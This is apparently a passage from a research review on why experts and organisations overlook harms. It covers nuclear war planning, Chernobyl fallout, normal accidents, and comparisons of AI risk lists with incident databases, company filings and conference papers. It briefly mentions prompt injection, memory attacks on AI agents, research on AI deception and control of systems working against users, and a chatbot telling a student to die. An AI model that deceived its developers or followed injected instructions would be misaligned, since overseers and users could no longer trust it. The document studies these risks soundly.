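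Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem on a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic and found that it reduced people's confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did. This may help an overconfident team, but a team can become less confident without finding the risk that matters.

### Software that suggests harms

Several research groups have built tools that suggest possible harms to AI developers while they are designing a product. AHA!, by Buçinca and colleagues (2023), combines types of AI misbehaviour with the people a system might affect, and crowd workers and a language model then complete short stories about what goes wrong. The researchers used it to collect 4,113 examples of harm for five planned uses of AI. Nine specialists in responsible AI said it suggested harms they would not have considered, but some worried that reading so many suggestions would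 add a lot of work.

Farsight, by Wang and colleagues (2024), works inside the software where developers write instructions for a language model. It shows news reports of past incidents that resemble the planned product and suggests uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit. In a study of 42 people who build AI prototypes, those who had used Farsight became better at identifying harms without its help. This result is the most encouraging because it suggests that people learned something they could apply elsewhere. But the researchers tested them soon afterwards, on harms the researchers could already recognise.

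*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a newer tool of the same name that searches 2,034 recorded AI incidents for those most relevant to a new product. The tool compares the product with each incident on eight features, including the technology, setting and intended users, and on the wording of their descriptions. A language model then writes a scenario explaining how something similar could happen again. A team designing a medical chatbot, for instance, would see past failures of similar systems and could change the ratings of how likely and harmful a repeat would be.

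A language model judged RiskLens's recommendations better than a generic alternative's in 86.2% of comparisons, and Tang and colleagues checked a sample of its verdicts against people's. In a separate study, 21 people familiar with AI considered a wider range of risks and relied more on evidence from past incidents when using the tool. The researchers added 13 features based on what these users said was missing, such as vulnerable groups and existing safeguards, and the win rate rose to 91.4%. The rise is hard to interpret because they also rewrote the judging criteria to reflect the users' suggestions.

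Searching old incidents should help most with neglected risks, since a developer may never have heard of a failure that someone else recorded. A harm with no precedent won't be in the database, although a similar failure elsewhere might suggest it. The researchers also tested the original model on products added over the next 20 months, and it won 85.3% of comparisons. They tested whether the recommended incidents seemed relevant to those products, but did not check which products later caused harm.

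## Why organisations leave out the same kinds of harm

The mechanics in the car experiment each judged a single diagram, but American nuclear war planners had large staffs and several decades and still left out one of the weapon's main effects. To explain such omissions, researchers have looked at what organisations are for, whom they hire and who pays them.

### Blast and fire in American war plans

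A nuclear explosion destroys a city mainly through blast and fire. The blast wave crushes buildings or knocks them over. The heat starts many fires, which can merge into a firestorm, a mass fire so intense that it draws in hurricane-force winds from every side. By the early 1950s, US Air Force analysts gave each target a "vulnerability number" that they used to predict how much blast would destroy it, but they had no similar system for fire.

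Lynn Eden's *Whole World on Fire* (2004) traces this to the Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing. Officers who expect to destroy particular factories want to know what will bring down a particular building, so they hire structural engineers. The engineers collect data on collapsing buildings, and their predictions improve. Blast becomes the effect that the staff know how to calculate, which gives them a reason to keep calculating it. Eden calls the shared picture behind such choices an organisational frame. The historian Thomas Hughes quotes her definition, in which the frame determines "what counts as problems" and which solutions people will consider.

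The physicist Harold Brode worked on blast for decades before he turned to fire. In *Book Review on Fire* (2005), he agrees that structural engineers helped develop the targeting method and that no comparable fire experts did. He adds that the Americans who surveyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki were annoyed when fire damage made the blast damage harder to assess. Before a 1953 test in Nevada, the testers made a house highly fire-resistant to measure the blast properly.

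The planners did know about fire, as the declassified documents published in Burr (2004), *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, show. In 1952 analysts at RAND, the Air Force's research arm, expected a five-megaton bomb to cause a firestorm reaching four miles from the explosion. In 1960 the head of the Navy and President Eisenhower's science adviser objected that the new national war plan counted only blast. The planning staff concluded in 1961 that firestorms "may or may not occur" and left them out, so fire was an excluded risk from that year at the latest.

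Eden's "very conservative estimate" is that fire doubles the damage from a modern nuclear weapon. If she is right, the United States built more warheads than its plans required, and officials who relied on the blast figures underestimated how many civilians would die.

Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich (2015) give the best reply to Eden in *The Uncertain Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use*. They point out that planners had a good reason to include fire, because counting it would have raised every weapon's estimated effectiveness. The military spent years trying to predict fire damage and judged the results too unreliable for planning strikes. Zimmerman (2005), in a review also titled *Whole World on Fire*, adds that no reliable calculations of mass fire existed before the 1980s. He blames ordinary bureaucratic inertia and accuses Eden of imagining a conspiracy, although her explanation doesn't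 need one.

Fire damage was hard to predict partly because it had been studied so little, which makes uncertainty a weaker excuse for leaving it out. Brode thinks early targeting might have been different if fire had received the same effort as blast. In 1983 he and a colleague argued that planners could predict fire damage about as reliably as blast damage. But in the early 1990s Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the planning staff's deputy director, cancelled the research. "Fire is gravy," he said, meaning that it would make things worse for the enemy whether or not anyone measured it.

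That was a reasonable view for someone in Colley's job, because an officer who wants to be certain of destroying a target can safely count fire damage as zero. But zero is a very poor estimate for working out how many people a war would kill, and Frankel and colleagues accept that a rough statistical estimate of fire damage is possible for that purpose.

In *Response to My Critics*, Eden (2006) admits that she treated a disputed area of science as settled. She also wanted to compare American planners with British and Soviet ones, but could not find out enough about either. Without that comparison, it is hard to know whether an air force with a different history would have left out something else.

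The electromagnetic pulse provides a partial test within the same organisation. A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces this burst of energy, which can damage electronics over a huge area. In 1962, American scientists discovered how far it reached when a test over the Pacific put out some street lights in Honolulu, 800 nautical miles away. Over the next two decades, the military exposed its own equipment to simulated pulses and learned to protect it. According to Frankel and colleagues, nobody made a comparable effort for civilian systems such as the power grid. Because the physics was much the same in both cases, the military's purpose can explain the difference but scientific uncertainty can't.

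### Nuclear winter

Planners who did not calculate fires also had no estimate of the smoke. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested that smoke from a nuclear war could darken half of the Northern Hemisphere, cutting noon sunlight in summer to between a half and less than a hundredth of normal. A year later Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated the effect on temperatures. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war produced about 225 million tonnes of smoke, and temperatures on the northern continents fell to about −23°C. Soot that rises high enough is not washed out by rain, and sunlight warms it and keeps it aloft, possibly for years.

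Crutzen and Birks reported in 1982, almost forty years after Hiroshima, that smoke from a nuclear war could have a global effect. *Managing Technological Hazards* gives this as an example of a genuine scientific surprise, and Frankel and colleagues write that it surprised the Defense Department's own scientists. A 1966 RAND memorandum had mentioned that large fires might alter local weather, but nobody is known to have described a global effect before Crutzen and Birks, so the risk is best classed as unknown until 1982.

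Scientists still disagree about how severe the cooling would be. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) compares two studies of a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. Robock and colleagues (2007) assumed that five million tonnes of soot would reach the upper atmosphere and found that the world would cool by about 1.25°C. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, calculated that only about 0.2 million tonnes would reach the stratosphere, with no detectable effect on temperature. But when Reisner's group put five million tonnes into the stratosphere in their model, they found cooling of up to 2°C. So the two groups mostly disagree about how cities burn and how high the smoke rises.

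Research on nuclear winter had nearly stopped by 1991. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, attribute this mainly to the end of the Cold War, but also to impractical policy proposals and the mixing of science with politics. Malhotra and Jaworek (2023), in *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict*, argue that the wider consequences of nuclear war have remained incidental to nuclear policy. Officials have therefore largely neglected the risk since the 1980s.

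### Six things experts overlook

Slovic and colleagues listed six common ways in which experts overlook or misjudge a route to disaster:

| What experts overlook | Example |
|---|---|
| Human error | Operators at Three Mile Island misread the state of the reactor |
| Gaps in current science | Farmers used the insecticide DDT widely before scientists had considered its side effects |
| How the parts of a system affect one another | On the DC-10 airliner, a loss of pressure in the cargo hold wrecked vital controls |
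| Slow, cumulative damage | People recognised the danger to coal miners long before they noticed acid rain |
| People's responses to safety measures | Levees encourage building on land that can still flood |
| One cause disabling several safeguards | A single fire at Browns Ferry damaged all the emergency cooling systems of a reactor |

A levee can increase the average damage from floods even when it works as its engineers promised. Suppose a river floods a town once every ten years and does $1 million of damage each time, an average of $100,000 a year. A levee reduces the floods to one every fifty years. People feel safe and build houses behind it, so each flood now does $10 million of damage, an average of $200,000 a year.

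Slovic and colleagues called this kind of evidence anecdotal. They had one example for each item and no count of how often experts get the same things right. Experts can also worry too much about an item on the list. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that people in safer cars would drive more dangerously, cancelling out the lives saved. Cohen and Einav (2003) found that American seat-belt laws reduced deaths, with no significant sign of riskier driving.

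The list doesn't explain why these items are left out, but Eden's account would explain some of the omissions. Engineers who know about pumps and cables will fill a fault tree with pump and cable failures, and may have no colleague who studies how tired operators read a dial. Similarly, few of the biologists at Asilomar knew much about epidemics.

### Perrow's normal accidents

After writing a paper on Three Mile Island for the presidential commission, the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. The first is complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways their designers did not plan and their operators cannot easily see. The second is tight coupling, where each step quickly triggers the next, with little slack and no chance to pause. Perrow thought nuclear plants had both properties.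 A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department seldom disrupts the others, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

Nobody can check every combination of parts in a large system, partly because there are so many. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Most of these combinations are harmless, but analysts have to decide which ones to examine. Extra safety devices add parts and therefore combinations. At the Fermi 1 reactor, a metal plate that engineers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, causing a partial meltdown.

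Perrow also thought such systems place contradictory demands on their managers. Tight coupling requires operators to follow central orders at once, but complexity requires them to work out for themselves what is going wrong.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley disagreed. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant that had run dangerous operations with few serious accidents. They credited constant training, backup staff and a habit of letting junior people stop an operation. But they chose organisations with good records, which might partly reflect luck. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by examining close calls with American nuclear weapons. He expected the Berkeley view to hold up better, but found so many close calls that he sided mostly with Perrow.

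Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, made a more damaging objection. He argued that Perrow never defined complexity and coupling well enough to measure them, and that the theory fits very few accidents. Perrow himself attributed the Bhopal gas leak and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* to more ordinary failures. Hopkins doubted that even Three Mile Island qualified, because a similar incident at Davis-Besse had made it foreseeable and managers had failed to pass on the warning.

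### Cumbrian sheep farmers

In May 1986 rain carried radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. Officials first said there was no danger, then in June banned the sale of sheep from the area for three weeks. They expected the contamination to fall quickly, but it did not, and the last restrictions ended in 2012.

The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and described the episode in *Misunderstood Misunderstandings* (1992). The scientists had based their forecast on clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants cannot absorb it, without checking whether the Cumbrian hills had similar soil. The hills have acid, peaty soils, where caesium keeps passing into the grass and then into the sheep.

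The scientists also ignored what the farmers knew about sheep. One adviser suggested feeding the animals straw, which farmers said hill sheep would not eat. In one experiment, scientists spread a caesium-absorbing mineral on fenced plots and compared the sheep on them. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hills would lose condition in pens, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment. Wynne thinks that experts who work with standard conditions tend to overlook local differences or to treat people who mention them as ignorant.

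This is good evidence that specialists can waste time by not asking farmers. Asking might not have prevented the main mistake, though, because the farmers knew about grazing but not about the chemistry of caesium. Soil scientists had published relevant work in the 1960s, so the missing expert was arguably another scientist. Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002) defend the farmers as experts in their own right, but warn against concluding that anyone's opinion is as good as a specialist's. People's own observations can mislead them, as happened with parents who refused the MMR vaccine because of what they had seen in their children.

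### Research that nobody pays for

Studying a harm costs money, and the people who would suffer from it often have none to spend on research. Frickel and colleagues (2010) use the term "undone science" for research that funders neglect although communities or campaigners think it worthwhile. A company has little reason to pay for a study that might lead to restrictions on its product, and a government agency usually pays for research on its own duties. An assessor who later searches the literature finds no evidence of harm and may not notice that no one has studied it.

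Research on nuclear weapons left out some kinds of harm even though money was plentiful. Frankel and colleagues estimate that less than 0.5% of American spending on nuclear weapons went into studying their effects. Total spending was at least $8 trillion by 1996, in 2012 prices, so that share could have been as much as $40 billion. Yet they report that the social and psychological effects of nuclear war were never on any funder's agenda. This suggests that the purpose of funding matters more than the amount. Recently a charity, Open Philanthropy, funded work on the wider effects, and Scouras and colleagues credit its grant with many studies of the consequences for oceans, food and the economy.

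Money can also influence what researchers conclude. Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 by authors with links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The quality of the articles did not explain the difference. Research that was never done is harder to measure than slanted research because it leaves no record.

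An organisation with a financial interest in a conclusion may still be right. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that university scientists have generally predicted severe cooling after a nuclear war, while scientists at the laboratories that design American weapons have generally doubted it. The laboratories stand to gain from a larger arsenal, but their scientists' doubts may be correct. Funders must also turn down most proposals, and many of the harms they decline to study will turn out to be trivial or imaginary.

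### Everyone selects

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that no group can worry about everything, so each picks the worries that support its way of life. One of their examples is the Lele of what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, who suffered from many tropical diseases but focused on lightning, infertility and bronchitis, which they blamed on the misconduct of particular people. Douglas and Wildavsky thought that large hierarchical organisations and businesses in America were inclined to trust technology, while environmental groups, which members can leave at any time, held together by warning of pollution and catastrophe caused by outsiders.

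This argument also applies to people who criticise experts for leaving out harms, because they are selective too. Opponents of nuclear power, for example, talked much more about reactor accidents than about the smoke from the coal plants that would run instead. In the dispute over nuclear winter, both sides had political reasons to care about the answer.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. Dan Kahan and colleagues have found in many surveys that Americans' cultural values predict which risks they worry about. Lennart Sjöberg found that such values usually explain only about 5 to 10% of the variation in how large people think a risk is. Douglas and Wildavsky also said much less about which fears are justified than about why people hold them. Asbestos killed workers regardless of the inspectors' values, and a group can have selfish reasons for giving a correct warning.

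### What each explanation predicts

Some of these explanations can tell an assessor where to look, while others only give a reason to expect surprises.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Organisational frames (Eden) | Missing effects will be those that don't help or hinder the organisation's main task |
| Neglect of local knowledge (Wynne) | Missing harms will depend on conditions or habits that differ from the experts' standard case |
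| Unfunded research | Missing harms will be those that no funder has a duty or an incentive to study |
| Selection by values (Douglas and Wildavsky) | Different groups will miss different harms, depending on what each group wants to defend |
| Slovic and colleagues' list | Six named kinds of omission, with no account of who will make them |
| Normal accidents (Perrow) | Complex, tightly coupled systems will fail in some unforeseen way |

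Eden's explanation and the one based on funding are the most useful for prediction, because anyone can find out an organisation's purpose, staff and budget before a harm appears. They overlap heavily, since organisations pay for research that serves their purpose, so it is seldom possible to tell them apart from a single case. Both fit excluded and neglected risks better than unknown ones. But researchers have mostly applied them to omissions they already knew about, and almost any omission can be made to fit a frame afterwards. A fairer test would be to write down what an organisation is likely to miss and check the list some years later.

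Perrow's theory is useful for deciding which systems need wide safety margins or are too dangerous to build, as Perrow did when he recommended abandoning nuclear power, but it doesn't help with that list.

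## What AI experts list and study, compared with recorded harms

With AI, researchers can roughly test whether experts miss particular kinds of harm. Specialists have published dozens of lists of what could go wrong, which researchers can compare with public databases of what has gone wrong so far.

### Lists of risks and records of incidents

The largest collection of AI risk lists is the MIT AI Risk Repository. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 1,725 risks taken from 74 published frameworks. One classification scheme records whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether they do so on purpose, and whether it happens before or after the system's release. The other sorts the risks into seven domains, such as misinformation, with 24 narrower types within them.

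No single framework covers the whole collection. When the collection was smaller, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that even the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks in it. The true gap may be larger, because the collection would not include a risk that nobody had listed. However, some frameworks have a narrow purpose and were not meant to cover everything. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports nine more frameworks and about 200 more entries, though different frameworks often name the same risk.

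Three incident databases supply most of the records of harm. The best known is the AI Incident Database, where volunteer editors collect reports of harm or near harm involving AI and group those about the same event. It held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, based on 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). In one incident, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers. In another, criminals used deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos of real people, to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The second database, the AIAAIC Repository, is similar. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the third, the AI Incidents Monitor, which uses software to find cases in news from around the world.

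### Developers, researchers and incidents

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database with 967 risks from an earlier version of the MIT repository and with the risks developers described.

The risks listed by developers came from model cards, the documents that accompany models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing them. In July 2024 the researchers downloaded 461,181 cards. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of these the developer had not answered the template's request for information. About 2% of all the cards, 9,668, had a risk section with real content. These sections contained 37,401 mentions of risks, many copied from other cards.

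The team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to find these mentions and sort them, along with the incidents, into the MIT repository's seven domains. The model sorted each item three times, and the team kept a domain only if it came up at least twice. For the risks listed by researchers, the team used labels that people at the repository had already assigned.

| Kind of harm | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
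|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, toxic content and technical failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance on AI and loss of human control over decisions | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation accounted for about two-thirds of the malicious incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers tend to overlook malicious use and misinformation, perhaps because these harms depend on unpredictable human behaviour.

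The evidence about developers is fairly strong, since a gap of 18 percentage points is too large to blame on sorting errors, but the evidence about researchers is weaker. To check GPT-4o, Rao and colleagues also had it sort the 967 risks from researchers, and it agreed with the human labels 83% of the time. It put 32 risks (3.3%) under malicious use that people had put elsewhere. If it did this as often with the incidents, about three of the five points between researchers and incidents could disappear, although mistakes in the other direction would restore some of them. The same correction would leave more of the seven-point gap for misinformation. Many of the disagreements were not clear mistakes, because a fake news video, for example, fits more than one domain.

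A more basic problem is that a risk's share of a list does not measure how much it concerns researchers. A doctor who lists ten causes of headache gives brain tumours and dehydration one entry each, without believing they are equally common. About 160 entries, or 17%, cover malicious use, so researchers plainly knew about it and at most underestimated or neglected it.

Rao and colleagues also interpret a gap differently depending on its direction. When a harm's share of incidents exceeds its share among experts, as with fraud, they call it a blind spot. When the gap runs the other way, as with social and environmental harm, they call the experts forward-looking, because such harms develop slowly and seldom make the news. That may well be right, but the percentages alone would fit equally well with the view that researchers worry too much about society and the environment.

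### A ranking by security specialists

A ranking is easier to test than a list because it puts the risks in order. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, asked about 29 practitioners to score 20 security risks of applications built on language models. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, ranked the same risks by how often they appeared in 6,639 reported incidents. Both lead the OWASP project, so they were checking their own organisation's work.

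The expert and incident rankings agreed weakly, scoring 0.20 (plausible range −0.16 to 0.57) on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Misinformation ranked second by incidents, but the experts ranked it thirteenth. Prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a model reads, ranked first with the experts but twelfth by incidents.

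Lambros and Wilson think prompt injection ranks low in the record partly because companies' defenses prevent many attacks. If so, it looks less important than it is, as any successfully prevented harm does. The experts also ranked attacks on the stored memory of AI agents fourth, but these attacks rank sixteenth in recorded incidents, probably because the technique is new. In both cases the experts could be right and the record misleading.

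Misinformation is harder to explain in this way. But the practitioners were scoring weaknesses in software, and a fake video can do harm even when no software is faulty. The result also depends heavily on 342 incidents taken from news reports, and the researchers had not measured how accurately their software identified misinformation among those incidents.

### What companies told investors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must describe the risks that matter to their investors. These descriptions are not expert assessments in the usual sense, because managers and lawyers write them. But each one is dated, so readers can check whether a company warned of a harm before it occurred.

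In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the three databases into 9,001 incidents since 2016. For 1,901 of them, they found filings that a company involved had made both before and after the incident. A language model labelled the incidents and filings with the repository's 24 types of risk, and its labels closely matched those of a person who labelled samples of each. In half of the cases, the company mentioned the relevant type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing.

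Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of "social system harms", which include disinformation, surveillance, damage to the supply of reliable news, and concentration of power. Two November 2024 incidents involving Google's parent company, Alphabet, illustrate the difference. Its filings covered the type of harm that occurred when the Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the harm to independent Turkish news outlets, which lost 60–80% of their traffic after changes to Google's search software.

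Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether this pattern could be a coincidence that arises because companies mention some risks more than others. They shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents in the same year. With the types shuffled, companies would have given advance warning of 29% of social system harms, compared with the 1% they actually warned of.

The pattern fits Eden's explanation that American war planners left out fire because an organisation's purpose determines which effects it counts. A crash by a self-driving car can lead to lawsuits and lost sales, but harm spread across a whole society seldom gives anyone a claim against the company. System failures are well covered, with fraud a partial exception. Companies had not disclosed the risk for 42% of fraud incidents, many of which involved criminals advertising scams on social networks, where the victims bear the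 loss.

The law sets the scope of the filings, so these omissions are excluded risks and do not show that anyone at Alphabet was unaware of the harm. Disclosure has also improved, with the share of incidents that companies failed to cover falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Disclosure of social system harms has hardly improved, however, and companies failed to cover 67 of the 70 that have occurred since the start of 2024. The sample excludes private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

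### What incident databases miss

*When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) points out that all three main databases collect incidents from the news media. Slovic and colleagues found that newspapers favor homicide over disease in their coverage. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) expect the databases to contain too many sensational cases, such as deepfakes, and too few cases of employees secretly using AI at work or of problems that companies find in their own tests and have no duty to publish.

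Incident databases are especially likely to miss slow harms. The two that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, but a profession loses its skills gradually. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used software to search hundreds of millions of news articles in several languages, which should reduce the bias towards English-speaking countries, but it is also likely to miss slow harms. It counted a report as an incident only if the report identified who was involved, what happened, which AI system played a part, and when or where. These details are needed to match several reports of one event, but an article about students gradually forgetting how to write an essay would not have them.

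The shares also depend heavily on which incidents the researchers choose. Li and colleagues studied 499 incidents involving generative AI. They found malicious use in 198 (40%), and most of the harm fell on people who were not using the system. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbot failures from the point of view of the company operating the chatbot, and attributed 76% to flaws in the model and only 15% to deliberate abuse. Both teams drew on the AI Incident Database, but Le Jeune and colleagues, whose company sells tools for testing AI, included only failures that appeared in a documented conversation with a chatbot. This rule excluded cases such as a fake video of a company director asking for money.

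The technology had also changed. Velázquez and colleagues (2024) had analyzed 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI and found that most were unintended and harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. If they are right, an expert's list from 2020 might have matched that year's incidents well and still look badly wrong today.

Incident counts also don't measure how much harm each incident did. Allmendinger and colleagues treat an ongoing episode as one incident, which sensibly avoids counting the same harm twice. But under such a rule, one rude reply from a chatbot counts the same as an app that thousands of boys use to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. The databases therefore show how many news stories fraud has led to, but not whether it has done more harm than discrimination.

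Finally, a database of recorded harms cannot include catastrophes that have not happened yet. Suppose AI created a 1% chance each year of an accident that would kill a million people. The expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year, but after ten years there would be about a 90% chance that the database contained no such accident. A database of power-reactor accidents compiled in 1985, the year before Chernobyl, would have contained hardly any deaths from radiation.

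Studying near misses could help with this problem, as studying the stuck valve at Davis-Besse could have helped before Three Mile Island. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely used system for doing so. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, but only after someone has made them public.

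### What researchers publish

Experts' papers give some idea of what they spend time on. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) analyzed 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model sorted the papers by main subject, using their titles and abstracts. It classed 2,182 as AI safety and 4,226 as AI ethics, a field that studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it exceeded the number of ethics papers for the first time.

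Only 246 of the safety papers, or 11%, mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Safety researchers also seldom wrote about the catastrophes that the field is best known for. Just 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, had as their main subject one of four topics:

- deception by AI systems (14 papers)
- tests for dangerous capabilities (11)
- methods for controlling a system that may be working against its users (2)
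- biological risks (1)

Both percentages depend on the definitions. The analysis used a narrow definition of safety, taken largely from companies' frontier safety frameworks and the field's own research agendas. That definition covers work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. The model was told to class most studies of social bias in language models as ethics, and to put the reliability of simpler systems in a separate category. More safety papers would presumably have mentioned harm to people under the broader approach of the *International AI Safety Report*, which includes effects on jobs and human autonomy.

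The analysis also did not count a reference to catastrophic risk alone as a mention of harm to people. A paper warning that AI might kill everyone could therefore have been left out of the 11%. That figure is better read as the share of safety papers that mention the kinds of social harm that ethics researchers study.

The 1.3% figure understates work on catastrophes because each paper could have only one main subject. A paper on detecting deception by looking inside a model would probably have fallen under interpretability, the study of how models work internally (761 papers). A paper on tricking a model into explaining how to make a nerve agent would have fallen under red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses (422 papers). Adding just the papers on safeguards and on supervising systems that are hard for people to check would raise the share to 12%.

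Silva and Oduro mainly wanted to test whether AI safety research neglects harm to Black people. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. As the researchers acknowledge, this is partly because the definition they used counts most work on racial bias as ethics rather than safety. Other measures do not depend on that definition. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm in the language of safety. More than half of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences, which together published 2.5% of all the papers.

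The methods of safety research may also limit what it finds. About 94% of the safety papers used automated measurements, such as scores on a standard test, while about 1% studied people and 0.8% used evidence from systems already in use. Automated measurements are good at showing what a model can do but poor at showing how a year of daily use affects people.

The analysis covered conference papers and excluded journals, workshops, industry reports and preprints, where companies often publish tests of dangerous capabilities. The count therefore describes academic computer science better than it describes work inside OpenAI or Anthropic.

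*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) partly filled this gap by comparing 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, including work posted online by 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Injustice, facial recognition and the lack of any way to appeal against automated decisions appeared almost entirely in the ethics papers, and catastrophic risk, self-improving AI and collusion between AI systems almost entirely in the safety papers. Both groups studied flawed tests, weak regulation and ways to explain how models reach their answers. Ethics researchers had also begun to study malicious use, including deepfakes and ways of getting round a model's safeguards.

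Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4% of the papers as not engaging with the other field, and most never mentioned it. A paper on a narrow technical problem has little reason to discuss a neighbouring field, so the figure may not reflect a serious division. Papers by heart and cancer specialists could show the same pattern. A language model did the scoring, and its scores at first agreed only moderately with the researchers' own. Agreement improved after the researchers read the model's explanations and changed some of their scores, so the later agreement figure is not an independent check. Still, the small number of papers that connect the fields gives some support to the researchers' worry that problems on the border between them could go unstudied.

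### Which harms trigger action

Frontier safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds, such as whether a model can give substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. According to Silva and Oduro, the frameworks concentrate on three dangers: cyberattacks, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Most frameworks have no threshold for discrimination. Silva and Oduro mention two exceptions. The chip company NVIDIA refers the risk of "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee for review, and the Canadian AI company Cohere covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use. Companies also disagree about manipulation. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities its framework tracked, saying it would deal with the risk through other rules. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months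 later.

Thresholds suit harms that become possible when a model learns to do something new, but are less suitable for harms that depend on how many people use a model and for what. A criminal who clones a grandson's voice to ask for money does not need the most advanced system, and a hiring tool can be unfair at any level of ability. The companies address many of these problems in their terms of use and content filters, but their frameworks exclude these risks.

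The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has a wider scope. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to the makers of the most capable models. They must always assess the same three dangers and a fourth, harmful manipulation of large numbers of people or important decision-makers. They must also look for other large-scale risks, such as discrimination, environmental damage and harm to public mental health. The first draft, in November 2024, made assessing large-scale discrimination compulsory, but the drafters later dropped that requirement. A company that signs the final version must consider discrimination but may conclude that its model poses no large-scale risk of it.

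Incident-reporting laws use different criteria. Sidhu and colleagues compare several of these laws, and the table shows two alongside the frameworks and the code.

| Rule | What triggers action | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Most company frameworks | A test showing a dangerous capability in one of the three main areas | A model that treats job applicants unfairly |
| EU code of practice | One of the four compulsory risks, or another that the company judges to be large-scale | A harm that the company judges to be too limited |
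| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment | A near miss |
| California's law on frontier AI (SB 53) | Harm from a catastrophic risk, injury or death from a stolen model or loss of control, or certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer | Many small harms in separate incidents |

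The Californian law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A million separate frauds costing $2,000 each would do $2 billion of damage without meeting that definition. But the law is broader than the European one in requiring companies to report some kinds of deception by a model even if nobody has yet been harmed. New York has adopted the same definition of an incident.

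### Do other fields cover the rest?

Safety researchers can reply that they are not responsible for studying every harm AI might do, just as pandemic specialists are not responsible for studying road accidents. If ethics researchers study discrimination and lawyers study privacy, it is reasonable for safety researchers to keep a narrow agenda, as it was for Bengio and colleagues to limit their 2026 report to emerging risks.

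The paper counts support this defence for some harms. In 2025 the ten conferences published almost as many papers on ethics (1,213) as on safety (1,282). Over the six years, 1,778 of the ethics papers dealt mainly with fairness and discrimination and 976 with privacy and surveillance. Laws also address these harms. Discrimination in hiring was illegal in most rich countries long before language models, and European regulators can impose large fines for misusing personal data. People therefore have stronger legal protection from some of the harms outside the frontier frameworks than from those inside them, since most of the frameworks began as voluntary promises.

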